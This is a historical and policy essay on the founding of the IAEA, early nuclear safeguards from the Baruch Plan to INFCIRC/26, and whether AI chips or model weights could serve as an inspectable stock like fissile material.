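# The Origins of the IAEA, Nuclear Material Accountancy and the Search for an Equivalent in AI

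## Fissile material, safeguards and the search for an equivalent in AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, and checks that they do not use it for weapons. It was founded in 1957, four years after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it. Most United Nations agencies pursue a broad aim such as health or education, but the IAEA's future depends on a single technology, as its former official David Fischer (1997) points out in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*.

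The checking is largely bookkeeping. States report how much uranium and plutonium they hold and where, and inspectors measure it. This arrangement interests people who want international rules for artificial intelligence (AI). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls it "a widely invoked reference point" among those who would govern AI through its computing hardware. Whether it could work for AI depends a good deal on what inspectors would count.

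### Fissile material and how states make it

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, meaning material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In such a reaction, splitting atoms release neutrons that split further atoms, all within a fraction of a second. Physicists use the word more narrowly. The US National Academies reserve "fissile" for nuclides (types of atom) that can sustain a chain reaction with slowed-down neutrons, which excludes some nuclides that could sustain an explosive one. Under either definition, the materials used for weapons are in practice highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium.

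Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope a weapon needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass, usually with gas centrifuges. K1 Project's *Nuclear Weapons 101* describes how operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it very fast, so that the heavier atoms drift to the edge and the lighter ones stay nearer the middle. The gas that is slightly richer in uranium-235 then goes on to the next machine. Producing weapons material takes thousands of these steps. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, uranium counts as "highly enriched" from 20 percent, and bomb makers want about 90 percent.

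Reactor fuel is closer to weapons grade than those percentages suggest. Natural uranium has roughly 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4 percent enrichment there are 24, and at 90 percent there is one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. A plant that has reached reactor grade has therefore removed more than four-fifths of the unwanted atoms (ignoring the uranium-235 lost in the waste). This is why the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* describes the last stage of enrichment as easier and quicker than the first. Much the same machines can do both jobs, so a civilian plant is most of a weapons plant, which is an awkward problem for inspectors.

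Plutonium forms inside a running reactor when some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. It stays in the used fuel along with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste. NTI's *Nuclear 101* explains that reprocessing separates the plutonium chemically from the rest. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, ordinary chemistry can separate them without centrifuges, but operators must work behind heavy shielding because of the radiation.

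Making one of these two materials has been the hardest part of making a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives this as a major reason why the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium, and describes bomb design and assembly as relatively simple by comparison. In the Nth Country Experiment, Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, hired physicists to find out how difficult it would be for one more country to produce a weapon. According to Live Science's *Why It's So Hard to Make Nuclear Weapons*, the obstacle was getting the material.

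The phrase "relatively simple" should be read with caution. In *IAEA Safeguards*, a booklet for lay readers, the IAEA (1983) warned of a "significant technological distance" between having the material and being able to set off a device, and of a further distance to a missile warhead. But knowing the design has rarely been enough by itself, because a state also needs fissile material such as plutonium to build a bomb.

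The material is also unusually easy to detect. It is radioactive, so instruments can identify and measure it, and enrichment releases particles that can reveal the work. According to the IAEA's booklet, conventional explosives, poison gases and bacteria cannot be detected as easily or measured as accurately. It also notes that nuclear materials were at first scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries, and that other countries had no old stocks, so accounting could start from close to zero. Concealment is still possible, and several states have built secret plants that inspectors failed to find.

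### What safeguards do

Safeguards are the measures by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material and plants are not being used for forbidden purposes. The IAEA now states their objective as deterring the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting misuse early. An inspector who finds plutonium missing can only report it. The 1983 booklet states that the agency has "no means of physically preventing" a state from breaking its agreement. The state itself is responsible for guards, locks and criminal law, which exist to stop thieves and saboteurs, while IAEA safeguards are meant to detect misuse by the state.

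So whether the safeguard works depends on how other governments respond to an alarm. The agency's Board of Governors can cut off assistance, report the case to the UN Security Council, and demand that the state correct the violation. Beyond that, as the IAEA conceded in 1983, governments have been very reluctant to say in advance what penalties they would impose. A state considering diversion, the term for moving declared material from peaceful use to a forbidden or unknown one, has to guess how likely inspectors are to notice and how strongly other governments would react.

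Most of the time there is no diversion for safeguards to detect, but they provide reassurance, which is valuable to a government that wants its neighbours to believe it has no weapons programme. In 1982 the IAEA carried out almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities. It found numerous small anomalies, mostly printing errors, measurement errors and instrument failures, and concluded that the material under safeguards was still in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

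The IAEA can apply safeguards only where a state has agreed to them. The agreements with the widest reach follow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty treats the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, and every other member as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article I, reprinted in the IAEA Bulletin (1985), forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear explosives, and under Article III they accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, known as comprehensive safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. According to VCDNP (2024), a research centre in Vienna, the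 IAEA works in those states under "voluntary-offer agreements".

The treaty gives the second class something in return. Article IV promises the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. States without weapons have often described the treaty as a bargain and complained that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of it. The treaty bans only nuclear explosives, so a non-nuclear-weapon state may legally fuel a submarine with enriched uranium. Any member may also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Even so, by Baker's count, treaties commit all but ten of the world's states to not acquiring nuclear weapons.

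### Chips, training and weights

The AI models that worry governments are very large files of numbers, called weights. Developers produce the weights through training, in which thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve the model's predictions. The computing power used is called compute, and its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. After training, anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, which means giving it a question and having the chips calculate an answer. This is called inference.

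Generating one answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) estimated that running a single copy of a trained model might take only a few dozen chips. But models have so many users that running them already took up most of the world's AI compute when they wrote.

The same paper compares AI development with uranium processing. Miners dig ore, mills turn it into a concentrate, and a plant enriches it to a low or high level. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long and expensive, and their products have peaceful and harmful uses. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the comparison is inexact in one respect, because chips do the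 processing and data is what they process. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. The closest equivalent to enriched uranium, if there is one, is the model's weights.

That leaves two candidates, the chips and the weights, and one question. Does AI have anything that inspectors could count as they count plutonium?

### Five conditions for a countable stock

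A countable stock is a holding, physical or digital, that inspectors can measure and whose misuse the measurements would reveal. Something qualifies to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. The dangerous product cannot exist without it.
2. It is hard to make or to hide.
3. Inspectors can measure it, and nobody can copy it.
4. It is dangerous above a certain amount, and that amount stays roughly fixed.
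5. Misuse shows up in the count.

The list is original to this report, and no treaty or agency has adopted it, although much of it generalises the reasons the IAEA has given for singling out nuclear material. The conditions can be met to varying degrees, and even plutonium does not fully meet all of them.

The first requirement is that the material be necessary, because even a perfect count of an optional ingredient cannot show that a state has no weapons. Every nuclear weapon contains highly enriched uranium or plutonium (or, in principle, uranium-233, which is rarer and which the IAEA also tracks), so a state whose entire stock is in peaceful use has no nuclear weapons. Necessity is not enough, however, because bombs also need steel and wiring, which are too common to track worldwide.

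When only large, costly plants can produce a material, inspectors have a short list of places to visit. If the material is also hard to hide, they can have some confidence that the list is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. Measuring the material in a declared store shows whether the declaration is correct about that store, but not whether the government has a second store that it never mentioned.

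Bacteria are harder to account for than plutonium because they multiply. A laboratory could hand over every flask for inspection and regrow the culture from a drop that it kept back. Plutonium does not multiply, so if the records list 50 kilograms and inspectors find 50 kilograms, no duplicate of that stock exists elsewhere. A computer file poses the same problem as bacteria, or a worse one, because a copy is perfect and takes almost no effort to make.

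The IAEA estimates that making one nuclear explosive takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and it plans its inspections around those thresholds. They are based on estimates in a 1967 UN report. Skilled designers can manage with less, so the thresholds are somewhat imprecise, but they have been stable enough to support an inspection system for decades. Thresholds in AI have no such physical basis. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 350 million in 13 years, according to Sastry and colleagues, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A threshold set in FLOP can therefore become outdated within a few years.

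The fifth condition is easy to overlook because nuclear material meets it so naturally. If someone takes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store, the store is 8 kilograms short, and inspectors can detect the loss without knowing anyone's intentions. Counting machines does not reveal misuse in this way. A centrifuge that has spent the month making weapons uranium is still one centrifuge, and the same is true of a chip used for a forbidden training run, which stays in the same rack with the same serial number. The IAEA can rely on counting because NPT safeguards apply principally to the material rather than the plant, whereas a count of chips would be a count of machines.

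### Chokepoints and countable stocks

Much writing on AI and the IAEA conflates chokepoints with countable stocks, two kinds of control that are distinct in the nuclear record. A chokepoint is a step or input that every route to a technology requires and that few actors can supply, so whoever holds it can refuse to sell. A countable stock lets outsiders verify what the holders have, with the holders' consent, but gives nobody the power to refuse anything.

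Governments first tried to contain nuclear technology by refusing to share it. From the Second World War until 1955, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made it a crime to pass on nuclear technology, materials or information. By the early 1950s all three had weapons anyway, and France seemed likely to follow. Uranium enrichment techniques stayed secret even after 1955, yet by 1983 ten or more countries had acquired them. The IAEA judged that year that embargoes had slowed the spread of sensitive technology but would become steadily less effective, and might push some states to build their own plants outside safeguards. The agency had an interest in this conclusion because it carried out inspections, but the dates support it. Embargoes weaken with each new supplier, whereas verification can still work after dozens of countries hold the material, provided they let inspectors in.

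AI chips look like a stronger chokepoint than anything in the nuclear trade. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. They argue that compute lends itself to regulation because it is detectable and quantifiable, suppliers can exclude people from it, and its supply chain is concentrated. The last two properties describe a chokepoint. The first two go some way towards making chips a countable stock, but knowing how many chips there are and how powerful they are doesn't show how they have been used.

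The American export controls of October 2022 worked by refusing sales of advanced chips to China. As Ansari observes, the controls themselves provide no way to verify, after a sale, who is using a chip and for what, or to detect chips that reach a barred buyer through a third country.

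## From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA Statute, 1946 to 1957

The first detailed American plan for controlling nuclear technology rejected the kind of inspection that the IAEA now carries out. In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for talks at the United Nations. The committee handed the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority; the physicist Robert Oppenheimer; and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. After touring the bomb plants and writing for seven weeks, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

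### Ownership instead of inspection

The consultants, Barnard and colleagues, first considered the obvious treaty, under which each country would run its own mines, reactors and enrichment plants, promise not to make bombs, and let inspectors in to check. They concluded unanimously that this would give no security. Peaceful and military programs shared most of the same steps, so inspectors would often have to detect a change of intention inside a legal plant. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people as well as read instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. Few able people would want the job, and no country would want foreigners looking into its industrial secrets. The consultants also thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind and would not know how to look for a factory that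 worked on a principle new to them.

They proposed international ownership instead. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make dangerous amounts of fissile material, while countries kept the harmless work, such as most research. Inspectors would still look for secret mines and plants, but they would no longer have to judge what a mine was for, because a mine opened by anyone except the Authority would itself be a "red light". Making possession the offence would make misuse obvious, which is a different way of meeting the fifth condition for a countable stock.

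The scheme depended on uranium being necessary and fairly rare. If atomic energy could come from clay or iron, the consultants wrote, protection would be vastly more difficult. But uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into an explosive, but only with uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of both metals occur only under special geological conditions, so the Authority would have a limited area to watch.

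### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet replies

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), offered its audience a choice "between the quick and the dead". Baruch kept the international authority but gave it the power to impose sanctions on violators, and no country would have a veto. Just as important, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate system of control was operating and penalties were in place, as Evatt relayed the terms in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, an Australian diplomatic cable.

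Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first outlaw nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and the commission would then turn to controls. Each side's sequence suited its own interests. Baruch's would let the Americans keep the only bombs in the world while inspectors entered the Soviet Union, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm before any inspections began.

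In June 1947 the Soviet Union countered with a plan for nationally run programmes subject to reporting and inspection. Fischer calls it not unlike the system the NPT set up two decades later, except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans and their allies rejected it as inadequate. The commission met about 200 times without reaching agreement.

A softer American offer might not have changed much. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and Fischer doubts that Stalin would have accepted any of the approaches that Western scientists and officials had urged. Oppenheimer thought Baruch's version unrealistic.

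### The attempt to keep a monopoly

While the talks dragged on, the United States tried to keep its lead. In October 1946 a member of the American delegation suggested to Byrnes that the US and its allies should control so much of the world's uranium that other countries would have to renounce nuclear weapons to get any. This chokepoint strategy looked promising because few deposits were known. The United States, Britain and Canada formed a joint buying agency, which contracted for the output of the Belgian Congo and later of South Africa and Australia. According to Fischer, the agency got nearly all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc for several years.

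Congress also tried to control knowledge through the McMahon Act of 1946, which barred the exchange of information even on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed. Legislators had approved a version of the act before Baruch gave his speech, so Congress was already moving to restrict information when American diplomats offered to share it.

The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, surprising officials who had expected it to take as long as twenty years, and Britain followed in 1952. Norway and the Netherlands, which had taken no part in the wartime project, had a joint reactor running by 1951 and showed that they could produce plutonium. The uranium ring held longer but broke in 1963, when South Africa sold uranium to France without safeguards. France's talks with Canada had failed because Canada insisted on safeguards,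 and South Africa charged a third of the price Canada had quoted.

The lost years also created a problem for any system based on counting. By 1953, as Fischer explains, it seemed too late to verify that neither superpower had built up a secret stock of weapons or fissile material. Inspectors could still hope to start counting from near zero in the rest of the world, but not in the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the most to count.

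### Eisenhower's fuel bank

In April 1952 Acheson, by then Secretary of State, appointed a panel under Oppenheimer to rethink American policy. In its report of January 1953, the panel gave up on abolishing the bomb and concentrated on the danger of a surprise attack. NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) describe this as the "knockout blow", an attack big enough to wreck the hundred or so cities on which American industry depended. The panel's estimates of the number of bombs needed ranged from 600 to 15,000, which suggests how uncertain the figure was. If the United States and the Soviet Union kept their stockpiles and bomber fleets small enough, neither would have to fear such an attack, even though some bombs would remain.

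The panel also urged the government to tell Americans the facts about the arms race. President Eisenhower, who had just taken office, ordered a series of speeches called Operation Candor. Most of the drafts described little besides atomic catastrophe, and he never delivered them. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a much larger device, which Washington believed to be a hydrogen bomb. Around this time Eisenhower came upon a more hopeful idea, which he presented to the UN General Assembly on 8 December in the speech now known as Atoms for Peace.

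Eisenhower proposed a bank for nuclear fuel. The United States, the Soviet Union and other holders would begin and continue to contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles. A new international atomic energy agency would store and guard the material, then allocate it for electricity, medicine and farming. These contributions would reduce the amount available for bombs. Since the Americans had far more material and more plants to make it, they could give up large amounts and still stay ahead, while matching contributions would leave the Soviet Union with too little for a decisive attack. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, worked out how to protect the store from theft by diluting the material so heavily that making a single bomb would require a supertanker full of the liquid.

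The scheme's great attraction was that no inspector had to enter either country, because the agency would measure only the material it received. Eisenhower and his staff called this "Baruch by the backdoor". It was also the scheme's weakness, because the agency would have no record of the material a government kept, and that government could deposit one tonne of uranium while making two more for weapons. Strauss had also warned Eisenhower that, with hydrogen bombs, a given number of high-yield weapons would need only a fraction of the fissile material.

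The United States offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and promised to match what other governments gave. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. By the IAEA's later planning figure of 25 kilograms per weapon, the American offer was enough for 200 weapons, the Soviet offer for two and the British offer for less than one. Even these numbers overstate how much weapons material the governments were giving up, because the Soviet uranium, and probably most of the American, was to be of low enrichment. Meanwhile, according to Fischer, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700.

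The bank also had hardly any borrowers, because competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had told the UN and new mines had turned the uranium shortage into a glut. Fischer concludes that the main cause of the bank's failure was political. He calls it a "technical fix" that could not make two governments shrink their arsenals before they had decided to.

### Eight nations, then twelve

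The Soviet Union first responded that the powers should renounce nuclear weapons before anything else, and the United States decided to go ahead without the Soviets. An American deposit of nuclear material made little sense without a Soviet one, so in November 1954 the US ambassador to the UN suggested that the agency act as a clearing house, putting countries that needed material in touch with suppliers instead of holding the material itself. Early in 1955 eight countries began work on a charter, the Statute. Five of them (Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and, a little later, Portugal) had seats because they produced uranium. The agency they planned was rather like a trading company, buying and reselling fuel and equipment under a "General Manager".

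In July 1955 the Soviet Union changed its mind and joined the talks. A few weeks later the UN held a conference on peaceful nuclear energy in Geneva, with some 1,500 delegates and more than 1,000 papers. It was the first scientific meeting abroad that Soviet scientists had been able to attend since the war. Governments competed to release secrets, and France published its method of reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium. By the end of the conference, only enrichment and bomb construction remained secret. Expectations for nuclear energy were high. Strauss had already predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", and the conference's president, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, expected controlled fusion within two decades.

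The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India then joined the original eight, and between February and April 1956 the twelve wrote the Statute in nearly its final form. They gave most of the power to a Board of Governors instead of the conference of all members, including the power to approve safeguards agreements, appoint inspectors and decide whether a state had broken its obligations. India devised the formula for the Board's seats, which reserved places for the five countries most advanced in nuclear technology and for the leading country in each region that had none of the five. The formula suited the drafters, because nine of them could expect a more or less permanent seat.

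### Promotion against control

Both American and Soviet officials saw that spreading reactors would spread the means of making bombs. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, raised the problem early, and the American diplomat Gerard Smith had to explain to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that Molotov understood the physics better. When Soviet officials asked how the Americans planned to prevent the spread of bomb-making, the best answer Smith and his colleagues could give was that "ways could be found".

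By 1956, American experts had found few practical ways to safeguard nuclear material. They considered "spiking" it with strong gamma-ray emitters to make it easier to track, but found this impracticable. A task force estimated that one medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall, who ran international affairs at the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the country should abandon Atoms for Peace. According to Fischer, who cites the commission's official history, Hall concluded that it should not, because Eisenhower would lose face and other suppliers who worried less about weapons would take the business.

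NuclearPolicy101 is much harsher on the policy and argues that the sharing that followed helped countries including India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea try to make nuclear weapons. On this account, American leaders accepted loose controls because a few bombs' worth of missing plutonium elsewhere seemed minor compared with the Soviet arsenal. Congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 established that as much as 10 percent of nuclear fuel production could go unaccounted for even under strict inspection.

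The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, who drew on the IAEA's archives and interviews with former officials, sees the agency's two aims, sharing nuclear technology and preventing its misuse, as dependent on each other. Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024) discuss her book *Inspectors for Peace* (2022) in *Roundtable Review 15-24*. In her account, the IAEA began as a "development agency", and safeguards were an accessory meant to stop recipients from misusing its help. Developing countries disliked inspection, which some called great-power imperialism, and industrial countries feared espionage. They joined for the technology, which meant that safeguards could apply to a wide membership as they expanded.

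Roehrlich's account is persuasive about why states joined, but less so about whether the agency had to offer so much. The reviewer Akira Kurosaki points out that Roehrlich does not settle whether the IAEA would have lost its importance if it had restricted access to nuclear technology.

### What members agreed to

Eighty-two states met in New York in September 1956 to finish the Statute, and seventy signed it on 26 October (Bechhoefer and Stein, *Atoms for Peace*, 1957). It took effect on 29 July 1957. Bechhoefer, who had taken part in the negotiations for the US State Department, said their "most significant feature" was "that they succeeded", as quoted in the University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA*. They succeeded partly because the Statute required so little of states.

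The only legal duty a state took on by joining was to pay its share of the costs. It had to accept safeguards only if it received help through the agency or asked for them. It did not have to put safeguards on its exports, or buy and sell through the agency. Nothing in the Statute prevented France, which had sat in both drafting groups, from supplying Israel with a reactor and reprocessing technology. Fischer dates France's decision to do so to the Suez crisis, which broke out six days after the conference approved the text.

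Where safeguards did apply, the agency's powers were strong on paper. It could examine plant designs, demand records and reports, and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data". If the Board found a violation, it had to report it to the UN Security Council. India, with some French and Soviet support, tried to weaken these provisions and won a phrase limiting them to what was relevant to the particular project.

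The hardest argument was over plutonium. The draft allowed the agency to require states to deposit with it any reprocessed plutonium they did not need for their reactors. Bhabha objected that this would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate every country that took the agency's help. NuclearPolicy101 reports that the Americans had also wanted recipients to hand over their used fuel, and that Washington told its negotiator to give way when the talks stalled. France and Switzerland eventually found a compromise on the deposit clause, and the Statute kept the agency's right to call for surplus plutonium.

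Thailand proposed a late addition to the Statute that would let a state ask for safeguards on any of its own nuclear activities. In Fischer's view, the United States prompted the proposal. Some delegates thought it naive because no sensible government would volunteer for inspection, and the drafting committee did not specify who would pay for the safeguards. The clause later became a legal basis for the NPT's comprehensive safeguards.

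At first the agency had little to do. *Looking back* (1987), an essay by Fischer, lists four tasks that Eisenhower had in mind for it: to reverse the arms race, share out scarce nuclear material, apply safeguards, and act as the world's clearing house for nuclear information. In 1957 none of these looked likely to happen soon. The information was already public after the Geneva conference, and countries were getting their reactors and fuel directly from the United States and other suppliers. The IAEA did not carry out its first inspection until 1962.

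### Was there no disaster?

Governments created the IAEA before any country had used civilian nuclear aid to build a bomb, and no reactor accident had forced them to act. It can therefore look as if they acted before anything had gone wrong.

The effort at international control began in response to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which had killed about 210,000 people by the end of 1945, on the estimates that Fischer uses. The horror led first to the UN commission of 1946, which failed. It was not enough to produce an agency, which, as the University of Vienna project notes, came only after Eisenhower's speech in 1953.

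By then the American position had changed. The Soviet test of 1949 ended the US nuclear monopoly, and the test of August 1953 made a decisive nuclear attack seem closer. American companies also feared losing reactor sales to the British and Canadians, and in 1954 Congress rewrote the McMahon Act to allow nuclear cooperation abroad. By the end of 1959 the United States had signed agreements with 42 countries. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviet Union brought nuclear power to Asia first, "we shall have lost the battle". The IAEA's founders wanted to prevent future disasters, but they were also responding to a war, an arms race and competition for reactor sales.

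The agreements governments reached without an accident or a discovered violation to prompt them were also weak. Fischer, who helped negotiate the Statute and spent more than two decades as a senior IAEA official, observed that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when all was well and gave it a bigger role "when matters went badly". He had in mind the discoveries of safeguards violations in Iraq and North Korea in the 1990s, and the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

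The violations fit this pattern better than the accidents. Toshihiro Higuchi, another reviewer in Rentetzi and colleagues, concludes from Roehrlich's account that Chernobyl "hardly changed" the agency's role in nuclear safety, because few governments would submit their power programmes to its review.

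## The first safeguards, 1958 to 1968

For several years after its founding the IAEA had no safeguards and, as Fischer put it, "nothing to safeguard". American inspectors did most of what checking there was on nuclear exports.

The Statute's principle that inspection should follow the agency's help went back to closed talks in Geneva in August 1955, where American and Soviet scientists discussed how to stop countries from using nuclear aid to make bombs. *Negotiating Verification* (Roehrlich, 2018) quotes the American physicist Isidor Rabi, who wanted inspection to follow the goods like a term in a contract. A country that asked for a kilogram of enriched uranium would accept checks on that kilogram, without agreeing to be "thoroughly supervised". Rabi hoped this would keep politics out of inspection, but it also meant inspectors would see only what the contract covered.

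### Western Europe inspects itself

In 1958 Western Europe was the only region outside North America and the Soviet Union with plans for large-scale nuclear power. Six of its countries, including France and West Germany, had just formed the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM), and the United States was negotiating to help them build 1,000 megawatts of nuclear plants by the end of 1963. Under the draft agreement, EURATOM would apply its own safeguards to the American fuel and equipment. It promised only to consult the IAEA and to aim for a system "reasonably compatible" with the agency's.

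Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general and a former US congressman, sent angry telegrams to Strauss and then to Eisenhower. Robert McKinney, the American on the Board of Governors, warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". At a meeting in Washington on 6 June, Strauss took Cole's side, arguing that if the Europeans could inspect themselves, other regions might set up their own atomic organisations to escape international inspection.

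Eisenhower and the State Department cared more about tying West Germany into a united Western Europe. They could also point out that EURATOM had a safeguards system and the IAEA did not. The United States and EURATOM signed their agreement in November 1958. IAEA inspectors did not enter most of Western Europe until 1978, after a long argument over how to share the work with EURATOM.

The agency also lost Soviet support because of the agreement. The Soviet Union distrusted West Germany more than any other country, and it had now lost the prospect of international inspectors in German nuclear plants. It had little reason left to help build the safeguards system, and its diplomats sided with the system's critics, above all India. But the agreement can't fully explain this, since the Soviet Union had already given India some support in 1956, when India tried to weaken the safeguards clauses of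 the Statute.

### Three tonnes of uranium for Japan

In June 1958 India proposed, with Soviet backing, that the agency do without a safeguards division for the time being. The Board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6. Cole then set up the division, but it had little expertise. Carlos Büchler, an Argentine engineer who joined it in 1959 and became the first designated inspector, recalls in *Personal Reflections*, a collection of memoirs published by the IAEA, that only one of its five professionals had experience of accounting for nuclear material. He also recalls a senior colleague telling a staff meeting that an implosion bomb was not feasible because metals cannot be compressed, although the bomb dropped on Nagasaki was of that type.

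The division's first case came from Japan, which was building JRR-3, a 10-megawatt research reactor fuelled with natural uranium. Japan asked the agency to supply about three tonnes of uranium, half of what the reactor needed. Canada donated the uranium to the agency, which sold it to Japan for $35.50 a kilogram. Both governments wanted to put the Statute's safeguards clauses into use. The Board argued for several days in January 1959 before voting 16 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to approve safeguards written for this one reactor.

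The agency's *Texts of Instruments Connected with the Agency's Supply of Uranium to Japan* (1959) sets out the terms, which look strict. Japan had to report twice a year, mark every fuel element with a serial number and state its uranium content to within half a kilogram. It also had to report any incident in which it lost more than 150 kilograms, about a twentieth of the consignment. The agency's representatives could measure the uranium, take samples, test instruments and question anyone whose job involved the material. But they did not intend to visit until the reactor was about to start up for the first time.

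In 1961 the agency adopted general rules that exempted countries with small holdings, and Japan asked for the exemption. Japan's stock of natural uranium fell below the new limit, so the agency cancelled its safeguards against diversion at the JRR-3 reactor in a letter to Japan of March 1962. The reactor's uranium was the first material under IAEA safeguards, and the agency had not inspected it before they ended.

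### The rules of 1961

The JRR-3 debate had shown that the Board could not negotiate from scratch for every shipment. Drafting general rules took until January 1961, and India and the Soviet Union opposed them to the end. The agency published the result as *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/26. The rules covered reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, their fuel and the plutonium they produced, and small research facilities. They applied only to items the agency had supplied or governments had voluntarily placed under safeguards.

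For those items, the agency would first examine the design of the plant. The state would keep agreed records and send regular reports, and inspectors would audit the books and verify the amounts "by physical inspection, measurement and sampling". Inspectors would visit often enough that the likely measurement error between visits stayed within 200 grams of plutonium or its equivalent. In practice, a reactor that could make 1 to 5 kilograms of plutonium a year would get at most one routine inspection a year, and one that could make 25 to 30 kilograms would get at most six.

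The exemptions were generous. A state could hold 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 200 grams of plutonium or fully enriched uranium, before safeguards applied to the agency's supplies. For partly enriched uranium, the exempt amount in kilograms was 0.2 divided by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction. This exempted about 250 grams of uranium enriched to 90 percent, 5 kilograms at 20 percent and 125 kilograms at 4 percent. Squaring the enrichment made the limit much looser for reactor fuel than a limit based only on uranium-235 content would have been. The 125 kilograms contain 5 kilograms of uranium-235, which is 25 times the limit for the pure isotope. States with up to a kilogram of plutonium had to send one report a year and received no routine inspections.

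INFCIRC/26 also left out mines and ore-processing plants, which Barnard and colleagues had wanted an international authority to own. Even governments that favoured safeguards had doubts about the text. The British representative in the expert group that worked on a draft in February 1960 complained in *Agency Safeguards Against Diversion* that the draft left the Board too many questions to settle case by case.

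In June 1961 the Board settled a second set of rules, which dealt with inspectors. Under this "Inspectors' Document", printed in *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), the agency had to propose each inspector to the state by name, nationality and grade. The state could refuse, then or at any later time. If it kept refusing, the director general could take the matter to the Board. The agency had to give at least a week's notice of a routine inspection, with the inspectors' names, their arrival time and the items they meant to see, although 24 hours was enough after an unusual incident. The state chose where inspectors entered the country and what routes they took, and it could send officials with them. The rules took effect only when a government signed an agreement that included them.

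Many governments were shocked at the idea of foreigners inspecting what was then their most advanced industry, and worried about espionage. Inspections were even harder to accept because the nuclear powers and most of Western Europe were exempt.

A count of material can still be useful after a week's warning, because a government that has removed plutonium from a store cannot make more in that time. But it could borrow some from another stock that inspectors had no right to see, and these rules allowed a state to have one.

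### Learning to inspect

Büchler and the director of the division carried out the agency's first inspection in February 1962, at NORA, a Norwegian research reactor that produced almost no power. Norway had asked for an exemption, which the rules allowed for reactors under 3 megawatts, and the two men went to confirm that NORA qualified. The type of reactor already made this clear, but they followed the procedure carefully. They sent a formal cable to Vienna and never inspected NORA again.

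Inspectors got their real training in the United States, which opened four of its reactors to the agency for practice in June 1962. American officials had years of experience inspecting the countries they supplied. Büchler credits them with teaching the agency how to account for nuclear material, audit records and take inventory. He wrote in the 1990s that inspectors still used methods based on that teaching. By the end of 1963 the agency had eight agreements in force covering about 24 installations.

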